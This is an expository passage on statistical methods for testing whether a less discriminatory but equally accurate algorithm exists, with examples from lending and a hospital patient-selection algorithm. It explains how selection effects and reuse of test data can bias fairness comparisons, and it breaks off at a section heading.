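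Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show what a court could conclude without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and disparity by the gap in selection rates. Wherever an outcome is missing, they assume that the existing model's decision was correct, which favours that model as much as possible. If a rival still makes fewer errors in both groups and has no larger gap, it would make fewer errors whatever the missing outcomes were. They also show how to construct the rival with the largest guaranteed improvement, when one exists.

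This guarantee is strong, but few rivals could meet it in the lender's case. The lender's refusals count as correct wherever nobody knows the outcome, so each new person the network approves counts as an error. The proof also requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults among every type of applicant. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score cannot satisfy this condition, though one whose loan officers sometimes overrule the model might. Liu and colleagues are still developing applications to real data. Their statistical test for a less discriminatory alternative deals with missing outcomes, but it still requires separate data because it sets aside part of the data for its preliminary estimates.

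### Showing that a better model exists

A plaintiff might avoid the argument about one particular network by showing that the lender could have built some better model. On a fixed set of people with known outcomes, this is almost too easy. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule with zero disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever the lender's utility is no higher than

1 − min[ *n*₁/*n*₊ , *λn*₂/*n*₋ ] × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

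Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers. The shares of good borrowers in each group are *b*₁ and *b*₂, and *b*₁ is the larger share. As before, *λ* is the weight on approving bad borrowers.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are good borrowers, and *λ* is 1. A perfectly accurate rule would approve the two groups at rates 20 points apart. The way to close this gap with the least loss of utility is to refuse 200 good borrowers from the first group, which lowers the true positive rate by 200/1,400 and leaves a utility of 0.86. The lender's model in the earlier utility example scored 0.4, so a rule with no disparity could match it. But finding that rule requires knowing in advance who will repay. The theorem undermines a lender's claim that lower disparity is mathematically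 impossible, but it does not show that anyone could train such a model.

The scaling-law method of Cen and colleagues aims at models that a lender could actually train. Its goal is the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can achieve at each gap. Besides a small training sample and the sizes of the lender's model and training set, the plaintiff needs test data. The plaintiff trains small models with different penalties for unequal selection rates, measures each one's error and gap on the test data, and fits a curve of the form

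error = *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*^*C*₃ + *C*₂/*D*^*C*₄ + *f*(gap; *C*₅, *C*₆, *C*₇)

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *D* is the number of training records, and *f* is a fixed formula whose shape depends on the last three constants. The plaintiff then enters the size of the lender's model and its training data. If the resulting curve reaches the lender's error at a gap of 4 points, and the lender's model has a gap of 10, the plaintiff can argue that an equally accurate model with 6 points less disparity was attainable.

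The derivation assumes that group membership is independent of the applicants' other features and shifts the chance of repayment in one particular way. It also assumes that the best model of a given size falls short of an ideal model by the same amount, no matter what gap it is trained to have. Cen and colleagues consider this reasonable for large neural networks. The method is of little use for the lender's logistic regression, because a plaintiff could train models of the same size directly.

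They tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each, using 100 penalty weights and three training runs per weight. They broke one assumption by making group membership depend on two of the features. The formula still followed the measured trade-offs closely as they changed the size of the models, although many sets of constants fitted about equally well. They did not vary the amount of training data, so the tests don't support that part of the extrapolation.

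The figure of seven models comes from the seven constants. With only seven results, the plaintiff would have none left to check the fit, and measurement errors could change the curve considerably. Cen and colleagues recommend training more models if possible and acknowledge that the method has no measure of uncertainty.

They describe the estimate as conservative because better models than those the plaintiff trained almost certainly exist. That is true of the models' actual performance, but the plaintiff sees only measured performance. The curve follows the models with the lowest measured errors and gaps, and some of those measurements were low by chance, so the selection effect can make the attainable trade-off look better than it is. Placing the curve below all the measured points, which is one of the suggested ways to fit it, would make the lender's model look even worse.

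The method removes the need to project the performance of one network built by an interested party, but the plaintiff must still test the small models on people whose records were not used to train them. Cen and colleagues expect test data to be available because both sides use it earlier in the case. If the plaintiff has already used that data to choose features, penalties or models, it is no longer a test set for the small models either.

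## Eleven thousand models from twenty training methods

Researchers who compare fairness interventions usually have a clean test set, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion if they don't compare the interventions on equal terms. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identified two such faults in earlier comparisons. The methods started from base models of unequal accuracy, and they could leave unequal amounts of disparity. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both, trained 11,000 models, and found that the simplest intervention matched or beat every other one they tried.

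### Equalized odds and three kinds of intervention

They measured disparity by equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The violation is the largest difference between any two groups in either rate. If a lender approves 80% of the borrowers who would repay and 30% of those who would default in one group, and 65% and 20% in another, the true positive rates differ by 15 points and the false positive rates by 10, so the violation is 15 points.

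Fairness interventions fall into three kinds, according to when they act. Preprocessing changes the training data, for example by removing the correlation between race and the other features. In-training methods, or inprocessing, add a fairness constraint to training. Postprocessing changes how the trained model's scores become decisions, without changing the model. The version that Cruz and Hardt tested sets a separate threshold for each group. If the lender lowers its threshold for the second group, it approves more of that group's good and bad borrowers. The two rates might rise to 77% and 31%, cutting the violation to 3 points.

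Moritz Hardt had proposed this method with two colleagues in 2016, so he was testing his own idea. Hundreds of later papers offered more elaborate methods meant to improve on it.

Moving a threshold changes both rates at once, so thresholds alone often cannot equalise both exactly. The usual solution is to decide some cases at random, but this can reduce accuracy in every group but one and makes individual decisions unpredictable. Narla got different results from identical runs of Fairlearn's threshold tool until the code also set a fixed random seed for those decisions.

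### How to unprocess a model

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models. Model A had no fairness constraint in training, and model B did. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 82% | 30 points |
| A, with thresholds that equalise the rates exactly | 77% | 0 points |
| B, as trained | 79% | 6 points |
| B, unprocessed | 81% | 27 points |
| A, with thresholds that allow a violation of 6 points | 80% | 6 points |

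Earlier studies typically compared the second row with the third, where B is 2 points more accurate. This comparison favours the in-training method because B still has a violation of 6 points, while A had to remove its violation completely. The better comparison is between the third row and the last, where both models have the same violation and A is more accurate. Few researchers made this comparison because popular software could only equalise the rates exactly. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted violation.

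The other, less obvious fault is that B's scores might predict repayment better or worse than A's for reasons unrelated to fairness. To check this, Cruz and Hardt keep B's scores but choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the violation. They call this unprocessing because it roughly reverses postprocessing. In the example, it raises B's accuracy to 81%, so A's scores are better by 1 point. If B had reached 84%, its scores would have been better than A's, and the researcher should have tried postprocessing on them too.

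Cruz and Hardt demonstrate the same steps on two real models that predict income. As trained, one was more accurate and the other had the smaller violation, so neither was clearly better. After unprocessing, the first was still more accurate. When they applied group thresholds to both, the first was at least as accurate as the second at every level of violation.

### A thousand models for each data set

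The main experiment used five datasets of US census survey records from 2018, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The models predicted income, commuting time, public health insurance, employment, or whether a person had moved. The groups were the four largest racial categories in the data: White, Black, Asian and "Other".

Cruz and Hardt used four standard kinds of model, namely gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They paired these with two preprocessing methods and three in-training methods wherever the software allowed it, which gave 16 pairings. The four standard models on their own brought the total to 20 training methods. They trained each one 50 times per data set with randomly drawn settings, producing 1,000 models for each.

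They divided each data set into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained all 1,000 models on the training set.
2. They unprocessed every model on the validation set and picked the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring disparity.
3. On the validation set, they found the best group thresholds for that one model at each permitted violation, in steps of 1 percentage point.
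4. On the test set, they measured the accuracy and violation of all 1,000 original models and of every thresholded version of the chosen one.

They repeated the experiment on the same five data sets, keeping only the White and Black people, and once more on a survey of medical spending.

### One model with adjusted thresholds

In all 11 experiments, thresholded versions of the most accurate model were more accurate than the alternatives at every level of fairness violation, or matched them within a 95% confidence interval.

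The chosen model always used gradient-boosted trees. Its accuracy ranged from 71.3% for commuting time to 83.1% for employment. Before thresholding, its violation on the income data was 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with two. With two groups, the violation was below 10 points on four of the five data sets and below 1 point on two of them, so any intervention has little disparity to remove on those two.

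The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census data sets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness intervention. The intervention had helped by producing better scores, which thresholds then turned into decisions. However, one of the best in-training methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient-boosted trees, while finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

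In theory, this result is expected when a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, because thresholds on those scores are then close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a related result that postprocessing does as well as in-training methods if the base model is multicalibrated, meaning roughly that its predicted probabilities are right on average within many overlapping subgroups. Gradient-boosted trees often predict very well on tables of personal records. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they studied only equalized odds, so their results do not show that thresholds are the best way to reduce a gap in selection rates. Mathematicians have also constructed cases in which thresholds are not the best choice.

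For a lender, the greatest obstacle may be legal. Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants with the same score differently based on group. US regulators have been wary of this. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) proposes training a second model that adjusts decisions using only the applicant's original score and other features, so the lender doesn't need to know the applicant's group at decision time. Cruz and Hardt's result does not cover that method.

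### Which data chose and which data judged

Cruz and Hardt chose the thresholded model and set all its thresholds on the validation set, then measured it on people they had not used before. Testing on new people matters because thresholds fit the people used to set them. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports that its postprocessing methods, by design, meet the permitted disparity on the data used to fit them or miss it by as little as possible.

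Cruz and Hardt plotted all 1,000 models on the test set without first picking the best rivals on the validation set. The strongest rival at each level of violation is therefore the one with the best test result, including any luck in that result. This selection effect favours the rivals, and the thresholded model still performed comparably, so the finding is stronger than it would have been if both sides had been evaluated the same way. The rivals also had more chances to do well, since 800 of the 1,000 models came from fairness interventions.

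By contrast, two features of the design favor thresholding. A rival with a slightly better result still counts as matched if it falls within the confidence interval, which is a generous standard when the interval is wide. The intervals were widest on the medical data, where the test set had 15,675 people. Thresholding also used the validation set to control the violation, whereas the in-training methods could use only the training set. Some of the rivals' excess disparity may come from that difference. The comparison of two income models avoids this problem because both received thresholds set on the validation set, and the ranking held.

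Luck could have had only a small effect on the census results. The income test set had about 320,000 people. Suppose the smallest racial group made up 4% of them and a quarter of its members had high incomes. The group's true positive rate would then be calculated from about 3,200 people. If two models made different predictions for 5% of them, the standard error of the difference between the models' rates would be about 0.4 points. Choosing the best of 50 equally good models would produce a selection effect of about 0.6 points, far smaller than a violation of 38 points.

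Even a large data set can give a noisy estimate of the violation, because most of the error comes from the smallest group. In the example, a true positive rate of 60% in that group has a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 for a group ten times as large. With four groups and two rates, the violation is also the largest of 12 differences, so chance errors tend to push it up. On the medical data, if the smallest group were a fifth of the test set and 15% of its members used many medical services, its true positive rate would be calculated from only 470 people and could have a standard error of 2.3 points.

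### Fifty tries against one

Cruz and Hardt gave every training method the same 50 tries. Otherwise, a method can win because its inventors tried more settings. Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings of a new method but runs the standard method once. Every model from either method has a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 50 standard normal draws averages −2.25, so the best result for the new method averages 10 − 2.25 × 2, or 5.5 points. The standard method averages 10, so the new method looks 4.5 points fairer although the two are equally fair. If the standard method got 10 tries, the false advantage would shrink to 1.4 points.

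A fresh test set would remove this false advantage, but it would not always make the comparison fair. If the true gaps of both methods' models varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, in 50 tries the researcher would also find a model that really is about 1 point better than average. That difference would appear on the test set too, and the researcher might credit the new method with an improvement that 50 tries of the standard method would also have produced.

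The settings of the baseline can matter as much as the number of tries. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 13 interventions with ordinary training on image data. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models had to recognise wavy hair, and disparity was the difference in accuracy between men and women. Ordinary training had a gap of 6.76 points with one standard optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) and 7.89 with another. Only 3 of the 13 interventions had a smaller gap than the first baseline, but 12 had a smaller gap than the second. A researcher who used only the second baseline could have reported that nearly all the interventions reduced disparity.

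### Rules for trading accuracy against disparity

Cruz and Hardt compared models at every level of fairness violation, so they did not have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a reduction in disparity. A developer who needs one model has to make that tradeoff, and the rule used to choose the model can change which method ranks first.

In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) demonstrated this with models that guess a person's profession from a short biography. The data covered 28 professions and four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person came from a wealthy country. The paper compared four methods of removing group information from the models. INLP repeatedly deletes the parts of the text representation that reveal a person's group. ADV, DADV and A-ADV are variants of adversarial training, in which the model learns to prevent a second model from guessing the group.

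They applied seven selection rules to a development set, which served as the validation set, and judged the chosen models on a separate test set. Each model had an accuracy and a fairness score, both with a maximum of 100, and they combined the two into a distance from the ideal:

distance = √[(100 − accuracy)² + (100 − fairness)²]

| Rule for choosing each method's model | Winning method on the test set | Its distance |
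|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | A-ADV | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | INLP | 41.9 |
| Highest accuracy, with fairness at least 5 points above an ordinary model's | A-ADV | 39.5 |
| The same, with at least 10 points | A-ADV | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | DADV | 39.9 |
| Highest fairness, with accuracy at most 5 points below an ordinary model's | DADV | 40.4 |
| The same, with at most 10 points | ADV | 41.2 |

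Each of the four methods wins under at least one rule. Some wins are narrow, such as ADV's lead of only 0.7 under the last rule, so part of the order may be due to chance. But the choice of rule clearly matters. Under the rule of highest fairness, the model chosen for INLP had a perfect fairness score and an accuracy of 29.8%. About 30% of people in the training data were professors, so a model that labeled everyone a professor would have done equally well.

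A model can also pass a rule with a cut-off by luck, as the lender's winner did with the four-fifths rule. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) suggests repeating training and validation on many resamples of the data, then comparing methods by the whole spread of their results. The developer can use a score that penalises a model more for falling short of the required fairness than for exceeding it.

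Han and colleagues preferred to avoid selection by measuring the area under each method's whole curve of accuracy against fairness. DADV came first by that measure, just ahead of A-ADV. Using the area removes the arbitrary selection rule, but it may not remove the selection effect. If researchers draw the curve through the best test results, a method with more tries has more chances of a lucky point.

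### Validation verdicts on seven image data sets

Tan and colleagues also examined how well a choice made on validation data carries over to test data. Their seven data sets included images of faces, skin lesions and birds. They split six of them into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test images, and the seventh came with its own split. For each combination of method and data set, they searched through 100 to 200 settings, chose among them using the validation set, and averaged the test results over five runs.

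For ordinary training, they chose the model closest to an ideal point at which each group had its best observed accuracy. On the medical images, they used a related measure that suits rare diseases. They then compared each intervention's candidate models with this baseline. If any candidates were better for both groups, they chose the one with the smallest gap. Otherwise they looked for one that helped the worse-off group but harmed the better-off one, and if there was none, they chose the candidate closest to the baseline. The rule never allowed a model that helped the better-off group and harmed the other.

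For three of the methods, they compared these rules with choosing the most accurate model. The fairness-conscious rule gave a smaller gap on the test set in 16 of the 21 combinations of method and data set, the same gap in 2 and a larger one in 3. With ordinary training on skin lesions, for example, the gap fell from 5.30 to 4.11 points with no loss of performance. But the rule made the gap larger for both interventions on that data set, whose test set had only about 1,000 images.

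The validation results were much less reliable than the averages suggest. The chosen model fell into the same category on the test set as on the validation set in only 49 of 90 cases. In 13 cases it helped the better-off group and harmed the other, which the rule was designed to prevent. Some of these changes are trivial, because a tiny difference can move a model close to the baseline into another category. One intervention, which retrains only a network's last layer, beat the baseline for both groups in all seven cases on the validation set but in only two on the test set. On CelebA its average accuracy differed from the baseline's by 0.01 points.

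Two of the interventions, OxonFair and FIS, also used the validation set to adjust the model itself. OxonFair enforced its fairness constraint on that set, and FIS picked additional training images according to their effect on validation results. Because the validation set was partly a training set for these methods, their validation results were likely to be too favourable. FIS was better for both groups on two data sets at validation but on none at testing.

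The most consistent intervention was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images without using group membership. It was better for both groups on all seven data sets, in validation and in testing. Tan and colleagues recommend it as a way to improve fairness without harming anyone. However, whether it narrows the gap between groups depends on the measure. Compared with ordinary training, the average gap in selection rates was smaller on five of the seven data sets, but the gap in accuracy was larger on five. The better-off group often gained more than the other group.

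The benchmark also included 12 open vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that answer questions about images. Tan and colleagues did not train or tune these models, so selection during tuning did not affect their individual results. Average accuracy gaps ranged from 2.1 to 11.1 points. Larger versions were not reliably fairer, and in one family the gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points as model size increased from 7 to 34 billion parameters.

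### Stroke predictions and the best of many combinations

In the FairSelect study of stroke patients, most single interventions failed to reduce disparity in new states. Souligne and colleagues, who built a toolkit with twelve techniques and seven types of model, also combined techniques from different stages. Only 26.2% of the combinations reduced the violation of equalized odds. On average, single interventions raised it by 7.2 points and combinations by 16.3. These averages cover all the runs, so they don't have the optimistic bias that comes from selecting the best ones.

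The study's lists of best results are less trustworthy. Souligne and colleagues tuned the models on the patients from Pennsylvania and Texas, about 30% of the development group. They don't mention separate data for choosing the best combinations, so they probably used the patients from the five test states both to choose those combinations and to evaluate them.

In the combination with the strongest overall fairness results, a random forest's violation fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. The groups were defined by both race and sex, and the test set had 679 Black patients. If half of them were women and 15% had strokes, the true positive rate for Black women would be calculated from about 50 stroke patients, and detecting one more stroke would change it by 2 points. Two or three patients could account for the whole improvement. The decision tree started with a violation of exactly 100 points and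 another model with exactly 50, which would be very unlikely if every group had 50 stroke patients, so some groups may have been even smaller.

At least one of the listed improvements also appears to be wrong. The paper reports that a combination reduced a support vector machine's violation by 36.2 points, to 13.8, but it lists that model's original violation as 17.4, which would make the reduction 3.6 points.

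Souligne and colleagues could have ranked the combinations on the Pennsylvania and Texas patients and reported the winner's result in the five test states. The ranking might not have carried over, because those patients differ from the test patients. But the reported violation would have been free of the selection effect, and a hospital in a test state could have seen how a combination chosen elsewhere performed on patients like its own.

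## A hospital's patient-selection algorithm tested on data kept apart

Cruz and Hardt compared twenty training methods with one another. A hospital or regulator usually starts from one algorithm already in use and wants to know whether a fairer one could be just as accurate. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test for this question and applied it to an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. They use one part of the data to find an alternative model and another part to evaluate it, and repeat this over several random splits so that the result does not depend on one lucky split.

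### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had studied this algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). A large hospital used it to find patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra attention from doctors and nurses. The algorithm gave every patient a risk score without using race as an input, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3%.

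The records covered 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients. At the cut-off score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. This disparity is a difference in illness between patients with the same score, not a gap in selection rates.

The racial bias arose because the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because they have worse access to care, so predicted costs understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients ranked by predicted costs, and 26.7% of the top 3% ranked by predicted number of active chronic conditions.

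The choice of target affected who qualified. But a hospital defending its algorithm could still argue that any fairer model would make worse decisions for one group or the other. Auerbach and colleagues designed their test to check such claims.

### What counts as an improvement

An algorithm counts as improvable if some alternative is more accurate for each of the two groups and also reduces the disparity between them. The auditor sets a margin in advance for each of these three improvements. With margins of zero, any real improvement counts, while a larger margin for disparity makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. Because each group's accuracy has its own condition, an alternative cannot qualify by making decisions worse for the better-off group.

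The test then has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a candidate model, by any method.
3. On the test part, calculate a p-value for the claim that the candidate beats the existing algorithm by the chosen margins.
4. Repeat the first three steps over several random splits, and accept the claim only if the median p-value is below half the significance level, which means below 2.5% for a test at the 5% level.

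As an invented example, suppose the test part contains 10,000 White and 2,000 Black patients. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the algorithm decided correctly, disparity is the gap in accuracy between the groups, and all margins are zero. Among White patients, the candidate corrects 260 of the existing algorithm's wrong decisions but makes 180 wrong decisions where the existing algorithm was right. Among Black patients, the corresponding figures are 90 and 50.

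| | Existing algorithm | Candidate | Change (points) | Standard error of the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, White patients | 90.0% | 90.8% | +0.8 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Accuracy, Black patients | 84.0% | 86.0% | +2.0 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Gap in accuracy | 6.0 points | 4.8 points | −1.2 | 0.63 | 0.028 |

The auditor needs all three conditions to hold, so the conclusion depends on the weakest result, which here is the reduction in disparity, with a p-value of 0.028. That would be significant at the 5% level on a single split, but as a median over many splits it would narrowly miss the stricter limit of 0.025.

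The table uses simple formulas for the standard errors, while Auerbach and colleagues use a bootstrap, which estimates chance error by simulation. The auditor draws many new samples from the test part, at random and with replacement, and recalculates the changes in each one. The more the results vary, the more easily chance could have produced the original improvement.

### Why any method of finding the candidate will do

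The auditor chooses the candidate model using only the training part, so the people in the test part are a new random sample that had no influence on the choice. If the candidate is not a real improvement, its p-value will fall below 5% in at most about 5% of such samples. The limit is approximate because a bootstrap is accurate only when the samples are reasonably large.

This argument holds however the auditor produced the candidate. The auditor could have compared 10,000 random forests with 50 neural networks, learned from earlier results at every step, or written a rule by hand. Any selection effect from that search is confined to the training part. By contrast, the rule for when to stop retraining requires independent draws from one procedure, and the projections in the courtroom example required a mean and a spread for each training method.

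If the search is poor, the auditor may test a weak candidate and miss a possible improvement. The auditor therefore cannot conclude from a high p-value that the existing algorithm is the best available.

The argument no longer holds if the test part influenced the choice of candidate. Suppose the auditor trains two candidates that are no better than the existing algorithm, tries both on the test part and reports the lower p-value. With a different test sample, the auditor could have reported the other candidate, so the choice is not fixed before the test. If the two results are independent, the chance of a false rejection rises from 5% to 9.75%.

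Less obvious contact with the test data can do the same damage. An auditor who looks through the whole data set before choosing the input features has already used the test data, even if the model is never fitted to it. This is why splitting the data later could not have helped the plaintiffs' expert in the courtroom example, who had built the network after seeing every record.

### Rerunning the test until it succeeds

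A single split leaves an easy way to cheat. The p-value depends on who happens to land in the test part, so an analyst who dislikes the result can run the test again with another random split. Auerbach and colleagues treat this as a game in which the analyst reruns the test and reports only the best p-value. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in *n* tests at the 5% level would be

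1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64% for 20 tests, the same as for the researcher who tries 20 analyses in p-hacking.

Splits of one data set are not independent, because they reuse the same people. If each test part holds half of the data, any two test parts have about half of their people in common. If the candidate also hardly changes from split to split and is exactly as good as the existing algorithm, the results of any two splits have a correlation of about 0.5, and the chance of at least one false rejection in 20 splits is about 34%. That is lower than the 64% for independent splits, but almost seven times the stated rate of 5%.

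This dependence also makes it hard to combine the results. An auditor cannot treat 20 significant splits as 20 pieces of evidence, since an unusual data set would push all of them the same way. The median avoids the problem with a short argument that holds for any pattern of dependence:

- If no improvement is possible, every candidate in every split fails to be one, so each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.025.
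- The share of splits with a p-value below 0.025 is therefore at most 2.5% on average.
- For the median to fall below 0.025, that share must be at least 50%, or 20 times the largest average it could have.
- A quantity that cannot be negative reaches 20 times its average at most one time in 20, so a false rejection happens at most 5% of the time.

Halving the significance level corrects for the dependence between splits but reduces power somewhat. In most data sets, the dependence would not take its worst possible form, so a less strict limit would have been enough.

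Reporting the median also means an analyst gains little by rerunning the test. Suppose a typical split of the data shows an improvement of one standard error, for a p-value of about 0.16, and two splits have a correlation of 0.5, as in the previous example. The lowest p-value from 20 single splits would be about 0.01. If the analyst instead had to report the median p-value of 101 splits, the lowest of 20 such medians would still be about 0.12. With more splits, the median approaches a value that depends only on the data, so rerunning the test changes almost nothing.

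An analyst could still try different margins, accuracy measures or search methods and report the combination with the best median. Some combinations would do better by chance on the data set as a whole, and using more splits would not remove that advantage. The auditor therefore has to fix these choices beforehand, as Black and colleagues proposed for fairness testing in general after their ten-split experiment.

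### What the hospital data established

Auerbach and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that reducing the hospital algorithm's disparity must make it less accurate. This result goes further than the earlier finding that predicting a different target changes who qualifies. It counts against the defence that accurate predictions required the disparity.

The result shows that a better algorithm exists, but it does not establish that any particular candidate is better, because each split produces its own candidate and the median summarises the evidence from all of them. If the hospital then trains a final model on all the data used in the splits, it would need new patients to test that model, or data set aside before the splits were made.

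The choice of accuracy measure matters as much as the statistics. The original algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but costs are a poor stand-in for health. An insurer that wanted to forecast spending could reject a model that predicts chronic conditions because it forecasts spending less accurately. An auditor can run the same test with costs as the measure of accuracy, but a rejection under one measure doesn't imply a rejection under the other. Counts of chronic conditions are also imperfect because they include only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients see doctors less often, the counts may still understate how ill they are.

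### When the protected group is small

Splitting the data leaves fewer people for both training and testing. With an even split, training produces a worse candidate, and the standard error on the test data is about 1.4 times what it would be on all the data.

The groups being compared are small, even though the hospital data cover 49,618 patients. About 1,490 patients fall in the top 3%. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off were Black, which would be about 260 people, or 130 in half of the data. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group, the standard error of the difference between selected Black and White patients is 0.17 conditions with all the data and 0.24 with half. Either standard error is small enough to make a difference of one condition easy to detect, but not a difference of a quarter of a condition.

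Lenders can run into the same limit. Suppose a candidate model narrows the gap in selection rates by 3 percentage points, the two models make different decisions for 10% of people, and one group is so large that its sampling error is negligible. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.025, the lender needs about 870 people from the smaller group in the test part, or about 1,740 in total if the data is split evenly. If it has only 200 people from that group in total, it will usually miss the improvement.

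The auditor can reduce the damage a little. Splitting each group separately guarantees that the test part gets its share of the smaller group. A larger test part lowers the standard error but leaves less data for the search. Repeated splitting uses every person for both search and testing at different times, which makes the result more stable but doesn't increase the number of people in the data.

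### A test against every possible algorithm

A test that depends on finding a candidate algorithm can fail because the search was poor. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) avoid the search by estimating what the best possible algorithms could achieve with the available inputs.

They describe each algorithm by its average error in each of the two groups. One algorithm beats another if its error is no higher in either group, the gap between its two errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The frontier consists of the algorithms that no other algorithm beats. If the existing algorithm is not on the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

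Suppose a hospital knows only whether a patient's risk is low, middle or high. The numbers are again invented.

| Risk band | Share of group 1 in the band | Of these, share who need care | Share of group 2 in the band | Of these, share who need care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 20% | 80% | 30% | 90% |

The hospital makes an error when it enrols someone who doesn't need care or leaves out someone who does. If it enrols only the high band, it makes errors on 21% of group 1 and 33% of group 2. If it also enrols the middle band, the error rates are 27% and 25%. Enrolling a random half of the middle band gives 24% and 29%. An existing algorithm with error rates of 25% and 34% is not on the frontier, because this last rule has lower error rates in both groups and a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 9.

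Random mixing of this kind can produce any result between those of two algorithms, so the set of achievable results is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Knowing the outermost point of a convex set in every direction is enough to determine the whole set.

Each direction corresponds to a pair of weights on the two groups' errors. For given weights, the best algorithm makes the decision with the lower weighted error for each type of patient. In the example, enrolling the middle band adds 6 points to group 1's error and takes 8 from group 2's, so the hospital should enrol that band whenever an error in group 2 counts at least three quarters as much as one in group 1. Liu and Molinari estimate the expected errors for each type of patient from the data, find the outermost points for all possible weights, and work out how far chance could have moved them. They also estimate how far the existing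 algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier.

In a 2025 revision, Liu and Molinari applied the method to algorithms used in hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that improved both fairness and accuracy. This agrees with Auerbach and colleagues' result. Both tests probably used the same well-known data, and if so, the agreement is weaker support than a study of another hospital's patients would be.

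The drawback is that this approach relies more heavily on estimated predictions. The auditor has to estimate the chance that each type of patient in each group needs care, and errors in those estimates carry over to the frontier. The mathematics also assumes that very few patients are near the borderline, where the two decisions are almost equally good. This assumption can fail when the inputs take only a few values, as in the three-band example, because a whole band can be on the borderline. The 2024 version adds a little random noise to such inputs to avoid this, which makes them slightly less informative.

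The frontier also covers every rule based on the inputs, including rules a hospital could not explain or would not be allowed to use. Auerbach and colleagues can restrict the search to a type of model the hospital could accept, such as a logistic regression without race.

Another limitation is that Liu and Molinari use one kind of error for both accuracy and fairness. A lender that measures accuracy by repayment and disparity by the gap in selection rates needs two kinds. Later work by Liu and colleagues on missing repayment data allows this by describing each algorithm with three numbers: the error for each of the two groups and the difference between the groups on a separate fairness measure.

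An algorithm can also be on the frontier even though some alternative is more accurate for both groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who developed the theory of the frontier in *Algorithm Design*, showed that this depends on whether the inputs are "group skewed", meaning that one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. If they are, a designer who cares enough about fairness may be justified in reducing accuracy for both groups to bring their errors closer together. The three conditions of Auerbach and colleagues would never count such a change as an improvement.

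### A safety test that can leave the developer with no model

The tests so far examine an algorithm already in use. In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues describe a method, which they call Seldonian, that splits the data in a similar way during training. The user sets a limit on some undesirable behaviour and a maximum probability of breaking it. The training program uses one part of the data to find a promising model and the other part for a safety test. If the test cannot show with the required confidence that the model respects the limit, the program reports that it found no solution instead of returning the model.

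Suppose a lender allows the first group's approval rate to exceed the second's by at most 5 points and accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds this limit. It keeps 1,000 people from each group for the safety test. The model being tested truly approves 35% of the first group and 32% of the second, so its 3-point gap is within the limit. The standard error is 2.1 points, which puts the upper confidence limit 3.5 points above the measured gap. The model therefore passes only if its measured gap is 1.5 points or less, which happens about a quarter of the time. With four times as many people, it would pass about 60% of the time.

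The method can reject a model that meets the requirement, most often when the groups are small. The lender could improve a model's chances of passing by training it to have gaps well below the limit, though this would probably make it less accurate.

The guarantee covers one attempt. A developer who gets no model will want to adjust the settings and try again, but reusing the safety data turns it into a validation set. The developer needs either new safety data for each attempt or a stricter confidence level that accounts for all the attempts.

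### A held-out set that a developer can use many times

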